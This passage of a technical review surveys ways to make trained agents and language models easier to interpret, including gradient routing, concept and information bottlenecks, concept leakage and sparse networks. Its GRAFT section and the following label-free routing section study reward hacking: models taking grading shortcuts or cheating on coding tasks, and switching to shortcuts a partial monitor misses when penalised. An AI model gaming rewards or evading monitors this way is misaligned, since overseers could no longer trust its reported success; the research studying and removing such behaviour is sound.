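They also measured how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of a trained model, relative to the size of its weights. Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish region, as expected under absorption. But the rest of the network received updates of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English, although it had learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that an update's direction matters as well as its size. If they are right, the measurement supports absorption but doesn't fully explain it.

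Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar benefit in language models with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With half the labels missing, a model whose module for a field had been deleted predicted text from that field as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model trained with the labelled text filtered out did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. Much of the skill of predicting any text is general knowledge of language, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that most of the virology survived. Roland and colleagues also credit absorption, but say that they haven't tested it directly.

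### A removable adapter for unintended behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing from a gridworld policy of 273,000 parameters to language models with up to eight billion, trained by reinforcement learning. In its tasks, an unintended shortcut also earns reward, and a monitor detects only some forms of it. If training penalises the flagged attempts, those forms disappear but others can take their place.

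The GRAFT method freezes the original model and adds two adapters, small sets of extra neurons in every layer. Each attempt is used to update both adapters unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the removable adapter is updated, at double strength. The doubling keeps the overall pressure towards the behaviour the same, since a weaker update would act as a hidden penalty. The monitor never changes the reward, so training doesn't favour shortcuts that escape it. The researchers also run some "anchor" updates with only the other adapter active, usually on a task that has no shortcuts, so that it learns to work alone. After training, they delete the removable adapter.

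In the main experiment, a model with eight billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The monitor detected one of three kinds of shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 60.2% of puzzles in a version without shortcuts, and took a shortcut 4.7% of the time when one was available. During routed training, with both adapters active, it used the detected kind of shortcut in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable adapter reduced shortcuts of all kinds to 1.6%, and the model then solved 79.2% of the puzzles.

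Training with a penalty eliminated the recognised shortcut, but the model still used another in about 26% of attempts. Without any intervention, the model took shortcuts most of the time, and two of three runs collapsed. The most useful control had the same two adapters but let every attempt update both. Deleting one of them left the model equally good at the puzzles, but it still took shortcuts about 22% of the time, so the routing mattered as well as the deletion.

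When only half the puzzles allowed a shortcut, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. In six toy tasks with a much smaller language model, GRAFT left less unintended behaviour than any other method, but penalties often gave better performance on the intended task. The anchor updates in those tasks also penalised flagged attempts, so GRAFT's results there didn't come from routing alone. Without these updates, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two tasks and below the untrained model's in another.

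The method can also fail to remove the behaviour. In one toy task, the researchers swapped the forms of the behaviour that the monitor could and couldn't recognise, so that the monitor could recognise only about a fifth of the shortcuts the model took before training. The trained model still misbehaved about 60% of the time. After the same swap in two other tasks, the monitor could still recognise roughly two-fifths and two-thirds of the shortcuts, and the method mostly kept working. A few labels therefore help only if the removable adapter generalises from them to the unlabelled forms.

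These results are weak evidence for absorption, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. In the puzzle experiment, the unrecognised shortcuts never became common, even with both adapters active. Ward and colleagues suggest that an agent already collecting the reward through one shortcut gains little from finding another, so the removable adapter had little to absorb. This can't fully explain the results, because in some toy tasks unrecognised shortcuts appeared throughout training and deletion still worked. But in those tasks the sizes of the gradients didn't differ clearly between the adapters, whereas they did in Shilov and colleagues' work.

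### Doing without labelled episodes

Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent attempt to route gradients without labels, published as a blog post in 2026. It used a language model with four billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole in the grading. The average difference in the model's internal activity between honest and cheating solutions, taken over a small set of made-up pairs, gave a direction that might represent cheating. But this direction was too inaccurate at sorting the model's real attempts to decide which gradients to route.

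The experimenter then used the direction to set the starting weights of two adapters, hoping that one would absorb the cheating. With both active, the model cheated in 52.9% of attempts. Deleting the adapter meant for cheating reduced this to 19.5%, and the model solved about 17% of the problems honestly. But when the adapters started with the opposite assignment, the final model still cheated only about 22% of the time. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from deleting half of what the model had learned, whatever that half contained. Someone also has to write the example pairs, so the method can't find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

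### What a labelled region leaves unexplained

With gradient routing, a person knows which data trained a region and can delete the region to test whether the behaviour depends on it, but they still don't know how the region works. The ghost expert, for example, is an ordinary dense network, and a person can't learn from its label how it finds a path to the ghost. Roland and colleagues say that their method places no constraints on the representations inside a module. Routing alone does not make these representations easier to trace, though adding a sparsity penalty within the region might.

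The label may not describe the adapter's contents well. Ward and colleagues tried the puzzle-trained model on a different set of programming problems. With both adapters active, it took shortcuts 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and most were of a kind that the puzzles didn't allow. Deleting the removable adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, so the adapter had learned something broader than the shortcut the monitor flagged. Yet in four of five reworded versions of the test problems, the adapter barely affected the shortcut rate, and deleting it lowered performance by three to seven percentage points, so it evidently also held skills that the model needed to solve problems without shortcuts.

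Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as detecting a square and computing a path to it, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent uses that capability. An expert labelled "ghost" could contain either, and the label doesn't show which. If it contains the disposition, the ability to reach ghosts may remain elsewhere in the network, and further training could bring the behaviour back. If it contains the capability, other behaviours may need the same skill, because finding a path to a ghost is much like finding a path to a diamond.

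Controlling what trains a region doesn't control what information it carries. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the code and 5 to 9 to the second. A separate decoder that saw only the second half had an average reconstruction error of about 0.08 on 5 to 9 and about 0.32 on 0 to 4. This separation required extra regularisation of the code, mainly a strong L1 penalty. Without it, even a network trained on only half of the digits encoded enough to reconstruct the others. Similarly, the diamond expert might still carry the ghost's position even though ghost episodes with oversight never updated it.

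Deleting a region can also make it look more important than it is. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a language model on children's stories and routed repeated stories to one set of neurons and all other stories to another. Removing the first set made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. The two sets had learned from different data but had always worked together in the forward pass, so each had adapted to the other's output.

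This is the same process as absorption. If the region supplies 9 of the required 10, the rest of the network learns to supply only 1. That is useful when the output belongs to a behaviour the trainer wants to delete, but harmful when it belongs to a general skill. The harm seems to appear in Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, which used a language model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the virology neurons increased the prediction loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, slightly more than the 1.69 increase on the virology text. The damage became specific to virology only after a little more training on web text.

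Later methods reduce this dependence by training the network without the region part of the time. Shilov and colleagues switch it off for text known to be unrelated, and Ward and colleagues use their anchor updates. A drop in an agent's return after deleting a region is better evidence of what the region does if the rest of the policy has already learned to work without it.

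## Bottlenecks on what a policy knows and uses

A bottleneck is a layer or a penalty that limits what information passes from the observation to the action, whereas gradient routing only controls which episodes update a part of the network. There are three main kinds of bottleneck. An information bottleneck limits how many bits about the observation reach the action. A discrete bottleneck forces the network's internal activity into one of a fixed number of codes. A concept bottleneck, described earlier, limits the policy to concepts that a person has named.

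### Paying for bits

Mutual information, written I(X; Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X. If Z records only whether the grid agent's goal is to the left or right, and the two are equally likely, I(X; Z) is 1 bit, however many coordinates the observation X contains. The information-bottleneck objective comes from supervised learning, where it looks for an internal code Z that maximises

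I(Z; Y) − β·I(X; Z).

Here Y is the correct answer and β sets the strength of the penalty on information Z carries about X. Pei and Hou (2019) adapted this to agents in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the first term with the ordinary training objective, J. The policy sees only Z, and training maximises J(Z) − β·I(X; Z).

Calculating I(X; Z) exactly would require knowing how often each code occurs across all observations. Researchers therefore minimise an upper bound, called the variational bound:

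I(X; Z) ≤ average of log [p(z | x) / m(z)].

In this formula, p(z | x) is the probability that the network produces code z from observation x, and m(z) is an estimate of how often it produces z overall. The bound is exact if the estimate is right. Suppose the grid agent's code has two values, "goal left" and "goal right", and m gives each a probability of 0.5. If the network always produces the right value, the bound is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit per step. If it produces the wrong value 10% of the time, the bound falls to 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) ≈ 0.53 bits. Training can therefore lower the bound by adding noise to distinctions that matter little to the return.

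An agent makes many decisions in a row, and the goal is usually on the same side as it was one step earlier. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses this predictability to get more return from the same number of bits. The method maximises return while limiting the policy to at most C bits per episode on average. It replaces the fixed guess m(z) with a learned model that predicts the next code from the current code and action, so the agent uses bits only for what the model failed to predict. For example, if the model has learned that the goal stays on the same side 95% of the time, the agent needs very few bits for the side on steps when it doesn't change.

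| Where the goal is at the next step | Cost with a fixed 50–50 guess | Cost with a learned prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the left | 1 bit | 0.07 bits |
| Now on the right | 1 bit | 4.32 bits |
| Average | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |

Ten steps take 10 bits with the fixed guess and about 3.6 bits with the learned prediction (1 for the first step and about 2.6 for the other nine).

At every step, the method subtracts λ from the reward for each of these bits, and training adjusts λ until the policy meets its budget. At λ = 0.1, a surprise of 4.32 bits reduces the reward by 0.43, so the agent has a reason to avoid situations that are hard to predict. Penalties on weights, by contrast, don't change the reward. In two simulated driving tasks, policies with tight budgets overtook fewer cars and kept further back from the car in front. They used more bits per observation when another car was within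 15 metres, and mostly avoided getting that close. So a compressed agent is simpler partly because it does simpler things, and studying one that rarely overtakes won't explain much about how an ordinary driving agent does it.

With 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a return of 3,562 on a simulated walking task. A recurrent network with a standard information bottleneck earned 1,978, and two versions without memory earned about 530. Eysenbach and colleagues say policies with few bits will often get less reward than unrestricted ones on the task they were trained on, and that this limitation probably can't be removed.

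### Whether a smaller code is easier to read

Most research on information bottlenecks in reinforcement learning has measured something other than readability. Pei and Hou wanted agents to learn from fewer samples. They also estimated mutual information during training on Pong and found that it rose and then fell even without the bottleneck. Adding the bottleneck only made both phases faster. Eysenbach and colleagues tested robustness and found that their compressed policies performed better when observations were missing or deliberately misleading, and when a simulated robot was heavier or had less grip than in training.

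The result closest to readability comes from a simulated running robot whose code has 50 numbers. The unrestricted policy used all 50, a policy limited to 10 bits used 10, and one limited to 0.3 bits used 2. Two numbers are far easier to plot against the robot's movements than 50, but Eysenbach and colleagues didn't investigate what the two represent.

Limiting the information in a code gives little reason to expect each dimension of the code to represent a recognizable concept, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. A code that holds the goal's x and y coordinates carries as much information as one that holds x + y and x − y, or any other reversible scrambling of the two. A bit limit can therefore remove what a policy doesn't need without separating what remains into recognizable concepts. It also leaves the networks on either side of the code as dense as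 before.

*Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that might help more because it removes whole features. Each feature i gets a learned drop probability pᵢ, and the penalty is the sum of H(Xᵢ)·(1 − pᵢ), where H(Xᵢ) is the feature's entropy, the amount of information it carries. A feature with 3 bits of entropy and a drop probability of 0.8 adds 0.6 bits. After training, features with a drop probability of 0.5 or more can be removed permanently. For the grid agent's eight coordinates, this would list the inputs the policy could do without. Kim and colleagues applied the method to features that a network had learned from images, which don't have names as the coordinates do. They used the result to calculate a bonus for exploring new places in a maze, and the policy itself had no bottleneck.

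A tight budget makes an agent more predictable in the sense that it can ignore new observations without losing much return. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that if the agent acts on its model's predictions instead, its expected return falls by at most R_max·√(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the budget in natural-log units (about 1.44 bits each). The loss is at most 10% of R_max when C = 0.02, but when C = 2 the bound equals R_max and guarantees nothing. An agent that relies little on new observations should be easier for a spectator to predict, but the result doesn't show that its network is easier to interpret.

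The information bottleneck restricts the architecture least of the three kinds. Any network can produce or use the code, and the code can hold anything that fits within the information limit.

### Turning a recurrent policy into a table

A recurrent policy is especially hard to interpret because its memory is a list of continuous numbers that changes at every step. If the memory could take only a limited number of values, a person could list them all and record which follows which. Koul, Greydanus and Fern showed how to do this in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018).

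Koul and colleagues start with a trained recurrent policy and record its memory and its internal summary of each observation as it plays. They then train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the observations, to compress and reconstruct these recordings. The middle layer of each network is quantised, so each of its units can output only −1, 0 or 1. If the reconstructions are good, the researchers insert both networks into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through the discrete codes. They report that performance immediately after insertion was often very close to the original. Further training to imitate the original policy can recover some of the lost performance.

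With B units in the middle layer, the memory has 3ᴮ possible values. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the method and illustrates it with three units, which give 27 values. Running the modified policy many times shows which values occur and how each observation code changes them. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has one action and a table gives the next state for each observation.

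Such a table makes some facts about the policy easy to see. If the next state depends only on the latest observation, the policy doesn't use its memory. If the next state never depends on the observation, the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions. A program can also check the table against formal requirements, which is the purpose of the 2020 adaptation. This check doesn't require interpreting the states.

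The machine's states have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means. With 27 memory codes and four three-valued units for the observations, the table has 27 × 81 = 2,187 possible entries, though a policy may visit only a small fraction of them. Koul and colleagues therefore minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same behaviour. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) argues that this can merge states with different meanings. Suppose an agent stands still in one state because a ball is on its way, and in another because no ball is in play. If the same observations lead to the same actions from both states, minimisation combines them, and the reader can no longer see a distinction that the network had kept. The 2020 paper starts from the unminimised machine and simplifies it in ways meant to preserve the points where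 the policy makes a decision, with case studies on seven Atari games and three control tasks.

This method is only partly a way of training for interpretability, because the engineer adds the codes after ordinary training has finished. The table describes the modified network, so it describes the agent exactly only if the engineer deploys that version. The underlying network can have any architecture, but the codes make its memory finite, so a policy with 27 memory states can't count to 28.

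### Sixty-four kinds of Go position

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) converted the observations of agents playing Go on a 7 × 7 board into discrete codes. After ordinary training, Pravetz froze the image-processing part of the network and used a clustering algorithm to sort its activity into 64 groups. A new policy then learned to choose moves from the group number alone, which can carry at most 6 bits. Pravetz calls the groups concepts, although nobody named them and a number like C16 has no meaning until someone looks at the positions it covers.

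The agent trained with PPO won 99.1% of games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, with this bottleneck and 98.5% without it. Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's group number with five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. This figure measures how often two groups lead to different moves. Pravetz presents it as evidence that the groups cause the agent's decisions, but the design already guaranteed that, since the new policy's only input is the group number.

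The ablations are more informative. Replacing the policy's moves in group C16 with random legal ones cut its win rate from 100% to 51.8%, although C16 covered only 15.4% of positions. The same test on C47, the most common group at 33%, lowered the win rate only to 90.6%. How often a policy uses a code is therefore a poor guide to how much winning depends on it. The test shows that random moves in C16 positions often lose the game, but not what those positions have in common.

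The high win rates are also weak evidence that the groups capture much about Go. Another agent learned by imitating GnuGo, and its network put every position it met into a single group. The policy built on that network responded the same way to every board and still won 98% of its games, so beating this opponent clearly doesn't require much attention to the board.

The groups also aren't very stable. Clustering the same data from a different random start gave an agreement score of 0.21, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance. A second measure, which is more forgiving about positions near a boundary, gave 0.59. As with the layouts from brain-inspired modular training, an analysis of one run may not apply to another.

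In the Atari game Breakout, the same procedure cut the PPO agent's score per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. The right move in Breakout depends on where the ball is heading, and Pravetz argues that the clustering grouped frames that look alike but require opposite moves. He concludes that the method suits only games whose situations fall into distinct types. That may be so, but the clustering also ignored reward and which action was best. Codes trained together with the policy might have kept the ball's direction, so the failure doesn't rule out discrete bottlenecks for games like Breakout.

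### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck splits the policy in two. The first part, g, maps the observation to a list of concept values, and the second part, f, maps those values to an action, so the policy is f(g(observation)). Training usually adds a second loss to the usual one:

L = L_RL + λ·L_C,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from their true values, and λ is the concept weight.

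In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) combined this with PPO to make ConceptPPO and tested it in multi-agent games. In one game, two agents share a kitchen and have to cook and deliver tomato soup. The concepts include each agent's position, the direction it faces, what it is carrying and how far the soup has cooked. The concept loss doesn't affect the reward, so unlike the bits-per-episode budget, it gives agents no incentive to avoid situations where concepts are hard to predict.

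Grupen trained ten policies at each of several values of λ, the weight on concept prediction. ConceptPPO matched ordinary PPO in every environment at values up to 0.5. Its performance declined above 0.75, and its reward fell to zero at 5 or more in all but the simplest kitchen. At those weights, learning to predict the concepts overwhelms learning to act. The training program also caps the total size of each update, which probably makes this worse, because a large concept term then reduces the reward term's share of the update.

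Because the concepts have names, a person can change a particular one and measure the effect. Grupen overwrote everything an agent estimated about its partner. Reward collapsed for a pair of cooks in which one fetched tomatoes and the other handled dishes, but little changed for a pair in which each agent cooked alone on its own side of the kitchen. Changing one concept at a time showed that the cooperating agents depended heavily on which way their partner was facing. To check that the drop didn't come from feeding the policy unusual values, Grupen repeated the test with the network's own average output for the partner's most common direction, and the reward fell in the same way. When he retrained agents without the direction concept, they relied on whether the partner was carrying soup. The tests therefore show what one trained policy depends on, which may differ from what the task requires.

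### Relations between objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which have two concept layers. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. In a skiing game, one path through the tree leads to the action "right" because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag.

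On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary networks trained on screen images, and slightly better on five. The comparison isn't quite even, because a person had removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, for some games, added rewards. In the skiing game, SCoBots reached human scores with this help, but without it they did worse than random play, as did ordinary agents.

The tree for Pong, built without human guidance, compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. Soligo and colleagues' sparse Pong policy also depended on the opponent's paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both their agents and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. An importance map, a common post-hoc method that highlights the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had looked sensible for the ordinary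 networks because it marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, the new agents could play whether the opponent was visible or not. This is one of the clearest cases of a readable policy revealing a fault that a person could then fix.

SCoBots are hardly general networks, though, because a separate program reads the objects from the game's memory, people choose the formulas, and the final policy is a tree. The tree depends on those formulas more than a network does. Without the relations, trees did worse on six of the nine games and networks on only one, because a network can compute distances itself. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated an imperfect object detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Networks trained with it learned comparable policies in every game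 except Kangaroo. For Ms. Pac-Man, the agent would also need concepts that describe a maze, which a list of objects doesn't provide.

### The price of labels

ConceptPPO gets its concept values from the game's code. In most real tasks, someone would have to supply them, and a standard method needs them for every situation the agent meets in training. In the experiments in *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), that meant between 1 million and 15 million labels.

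LICORICE reduces the number of concept labels needed by alternating between learning concepts and learning to act. The current policy plays for a while, and the program keeps a random sample of the situations it meets, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. Several concept networks then predict the concepts in each situation, and the program requests labels for the situations where their predictions differ most. It trains the concept network on these labels, freezes that network, and trains the rest of the policy with PPO. The cycle then repeats, because a better policy reaches new situations.

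| Task | Labels with no limit | Labels with LICORICE |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, from images | 4 million | 500 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 4 million | 300 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 1 million | 300 |
| Boxing (Atari) | 15 million | 3,000 |
| Pong (Atari) | 10 million | 5,000 |

With these labels, the agents earned nearly as much reward as PPO agents that received the true concepts directly. Having to predict the concepts therefore reduced reward only slightly, but the comparison does not measure how much the bottleneck itself reduces reward relative to an unrestricted policy trained on images. Each label gives the value of every concept for one situation, so 5,000 labels for Pong's seven concepts contain 35,000 values.

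The labels came from the games' code or memory, as a substitute for labels from a careful human. When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, as the labeller, agents reached 83% of the maximum reward on the door task and 88% on the obstacle task, but less than 25% on the other three. GPT-4o mislabelled most concepts in the two Atari games, where a position can take hundreds of values and some quantities can only be worked out from several frames. Newer models might do considerably better.

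The networks before and after the concept layer can be as general as any others, but if an action should depend on something missing from the list of concepts, the policy must either act without that information or get it another way.

### Leakage

The other way is the concept leakage mentioned earlier, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Even an accurate unit can leak. Suppose the grid agent's unit for "obstacle directly above" outputs 0.9 if there is an obstacle and the goal is to the left, and 0.8 if there is an obstacle and the goal is to the right. Without an obstacle, it outputs 0.2 if the goal is to the left and 0.1 if it is to the right. Rounded to yes or no, the unit is always right, but the rest of the network can read the goal's direction from the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. A person who sees the agent turn left after a change to this unit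 would conclude that it was reacting to an obstacle, when it may have been reacting to the goal's direction.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores for measuring this. The concepts-task score asks whether a predicted concept reveals more about the final output than the true concept does. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes it as

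max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value, y is the correct output and H(y) is the output's entropy. If the grid agent should go left half the time and right half the time, depending only on the goal, then H(y) is 1 bit. The true obstacle concept gives 0 bits about y and the leaking unit gives 1, so the score is 1, the maximum. The interconcept score similarly asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than their true values do.

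These scores require estimates of mutual information, which can be unreliable. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure on artificial data with controlled leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the kind of classifier used for the estimate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a simpler test, which gives the rest of the model only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. For example, if a policy could find the goal from the obstacle units alone, those units would have to be leaking information about the goal.

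Most of this work is on classifiers. Grupen tested agents directly in a game about cleaning up pollution, replacing every concept estimate with its true value as the agents played. This would have removed any extra information hidden in the estimates, so the reward should have fallen sharply if the agents had depended on it. The reward fell only slightly, which suggests a little leakage. However, true values also correct the network's mistakes, which could raise the reward and hide part of the loss. Comparing these results with a run that corrects only the wrong estimates would help to separate the two effects.

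One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no, so that 0.9 and 0.8 become identical. This can reduce performance, because rounding also discards the network's uncertainty about the concept. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the unrounded values to preserve that information. It trains the concept network before the policy, and LICORICE's freezing works similarly. Training on reward then can't add extra information to the concept units, but the policy can still use any that is there by accident. In one of Grupen's kitchen environments, blocking the reward's influence on the concept network made little difference to the final reward, so those agents probably didn't need much leakage to perform well.

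*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that an ordinary concept layer isn't a true bottleneck, because training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from storing other information. The paper adds an information penalty to each unit so that it keeps only what is relevant to its own concept. In the grid example, the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 carries information that doesn't help to identify obstacles, so training with the penalty would tend to remove it. The paper reports more interpretable units and more reliable interventions. An agent trained this way would probably get a lower return whenever its list of concepts was incomplete, because it could no longer store the missing information in its concept units.

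A hybrid version with a side channel avoids that loss, but its decisions may then depend heavily on the side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such models to their concepts can substantially reduce performance. The usual leakage scores can also fail to detect this dependence. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four image classifiers, with a single run of each. The model with the lowest leakage scored 0.0017 on the concepts-task measure, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it predicts its output from the image and not from its concepts. A low score therefore means little unless changing the concepts also changes the model's output.

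## The cost in performance and compute

To measure the drawbacks of making an agent easier to interpret, researchers compare it with an ordinary agent in at least four ways, and the results can differ. They usually compare return after both agents have trained for the same number of environment steps. They also compare return at an equal number of nonzero weights, the compute needed to train and run each agent, and how well each agent copes with conditions it didn't meet in training, such as noisy sensors.

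In the obstacle task, the length penalty that Soligo and colleagues used reduced the grid agent's return by 11.4% relative to a full-sized network, but left the actor with only about 150 parameters. A dense actor with 150 parameters would have only seven units in each hidden layer, and might well do worse than the sparse one.

### Sparse agents built for performance

Most research on sparse reinforcement learning aims to raise return or save compute rather than make agents easier to interpret. In *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots with 50% to 99% of their weights set to zero. On average, 80% to 90% of the weights could be zero with little loss of return. Exceptions included the Atari game Qbert, where no sparse network matched the standard dense one. With the same number of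 nonzero weights, sparse networks nearly always did better than dense ones.

The best method was usually gradual pruning, which starts with a dense network and sets more and more of the smallest weights to zero during training. It takes at least as much compute as training a dense network. Networks that were sparse from the start could in principle save compute, but they did poorly if their random connections never changed. Replacing the weakest connections from time to time helped considerably.

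Graesser and colleagues also varied how they divided the weights between actor and critic. Giving the critic only 10% to 20% of them lowered return a lot, whereas giving the actor only 10% rarely mattered. This is encouraging because the actor is the part people want to interpret.

*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) reports that pruning can raise return. The main experiments used DQN, an agent that estimates the future return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Widening the network made dense agents worse but pruned agents better. With 95% of their weights removed, widened networks scored nearly 60% higher than the standard dense network for DQN, and about 50% higher for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The better agent could still have fewer weights than the standard one,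 because tripling the width gives a middle layer nine times as many weights, and 5% of those is 45% of the original number.

However, pruning didn't help agents that had very little experience to learn from, and it helped an actor-critic method on only two of five simulated robots.

In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted random connections before training and never restored them. On hard tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, networks of about 109 million parameters improved as the share of deleted connections rose, with returns up to 40% higher than those of equally large dense networks. Networks of 4.5 million parameters improved slightly with low sparsity but did much worse with high sparsity.

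Sparse agents may also cope better with unfamiliar conditions. When Graesser and colleagues added heavy noise to the screen images given to trained Atari agents, sparse networks with a tenth of the usual number of weights did better than dense networks of the same size. With half the usual number, the results were mixed. However, the sparse Pong policy's dependence on its opponent's paddle suggests that sparsity doesn't guarantee robustness.

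### Why deleting connections can raise return

Large networks often train badly by reinforcement learning, so part of the gain comes from fixing a problem that is milder in smaller networks. One symptom is unused capacity. Ma and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns of activity the critic's units produced, out of a maximum of 256. The number fell when they enlarged the dense network from 4.5 million to 109 million parameters, and rose again as they removed connections.

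Another symptom is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn from new experience. This matters especially in reinforcement learning because the data and the estimates of future return keep changing as the policy improves. In the large dense critics, more and more units became almost inactive and the training signal weakened. Large sparse critics mostly avoided this. Ma and colleagues also tried resetting the networks during training, a known remedy for lost plasticity. Resets substantially improved the large dense agents but didn't help the large sparse ones. The reset result is better evidence than the count of inactive units because it tests whether lost plasticity was limiting the agent's performance.

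A third explanation is interference, where an update that improves the agent in one situation makes it worse in another. Two studies, one by Ma and colleagues and one by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, found that updates from different situations were less correlated in sparse networks. The second study also found that pruning gave better return than resets or penalties that keep weights small, so smaller weights or restored plasticity alone are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

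Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that improving the network design helped more than sparsity. The most useful changes were rescaling each layer's activity and adding shortcuts around layers. With such a design, critics still benefited from sparse connections that changed during training. Large actors did best with random sparse connections that stayed fixed, because changing them made the policy unstable. Agents of up to 362 million parameters that combined these choices kept learning where the original dense agent failed completely.

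### Why modular policies can still lose return

Graesser and colleagues removed 80% to 90% of the weights with almost no loss of performance, while Soligo and colleagues removed about 90% and lost over 11% of the return on two of three tasks. Network size probably explains part of the difference. The grid actor has only about 1,400 weights, so it has little unused capacity, and even the 4.5-million-parameter networks performed worse at high sparsity.

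Network size can't fully explain the loss of return, however. The grid agent for the key task lost 89% of its parameters but only 0.8% of its return, with hidden layers of the same size. In the obstacle tasks, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles as the penalty grew stronger. At still higher strengths they used only the goal's position, and return eventually collapsed. In the key task, both modules kept the input that identifies the correct key at every strength tested. The loss of return therefore seems to depend on whether the penalty removes information the agent needs. In the obstacle tasks, the penalty probably made the agents worse at avoiding collisions.

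The two kinds of study also choose how much to remove in different ways. A study aimed at performance can pick the level of sparsity that gives the highest return. Soligo and colleagues reported the loss in performance at the penalty strength where separate modules appeared, which may not be where return is highest. A weaker penalty might have reduced performance less but left the modules joined. In Pong, where there was only one module, later runs with pruning reached a perfect average score of 21 with 37 parameters.

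Favouring short connections can worsen the trade-off between sparsity and return. For a given return, Soligo and colleagues' networks were less sparse when the penalty depended on connection length, although swapping units made up for this, especially under strong penalties. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) compared several ways of wiring a network with a single hidden layer, each with 91% of that layer's connections missing, and averaged 30 runs on simplified Atari games. When the hidden weights were random and fixed, connecting each unit only to neighbouring pixels gave the best return in Space Invaders and the worst in Breakout. It was still the worst in Breakout when the hidden weights could learn. The result doesn't transfer directly to the grid agent, because its units could swap places while pixels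 have fixed positions. But it shows that two equally sparse networks can earn very different returns, and that local wiring isn't always a good choice even when the observations are images.

### Are networks pruned for return easier to read?

The studies that used sparsity to improve performance measured return and the health of training, not whether a person could understand the agent. Sparsity probably made these agents only slightly easier to understand. Removing 90% of 109 million parameters still leaves about 11 million, compared with about 150 in the grid actor. If the missing connections were chosen at random before training, their pattern also doesn't reflect what the agent learned. Gradual pruning is more promising in this respect because it keeps the connections that training made strong.

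Some changes that improve return could make a network harder to interpret. For example, a sparse critic with fewer silent units and more independent activity patterns gives an analyst more to explain. Norton argues that having few active units can reflect the structure of the task and need not be a sign of failure, as it often is in large dense agents.

Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits at a given level of ability by widening a network while keeping few connections. Running the single-weight test from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* on pruned and dense policies with equal return would show whether the benefit carries over to agents.

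### Zeros that don't save compute

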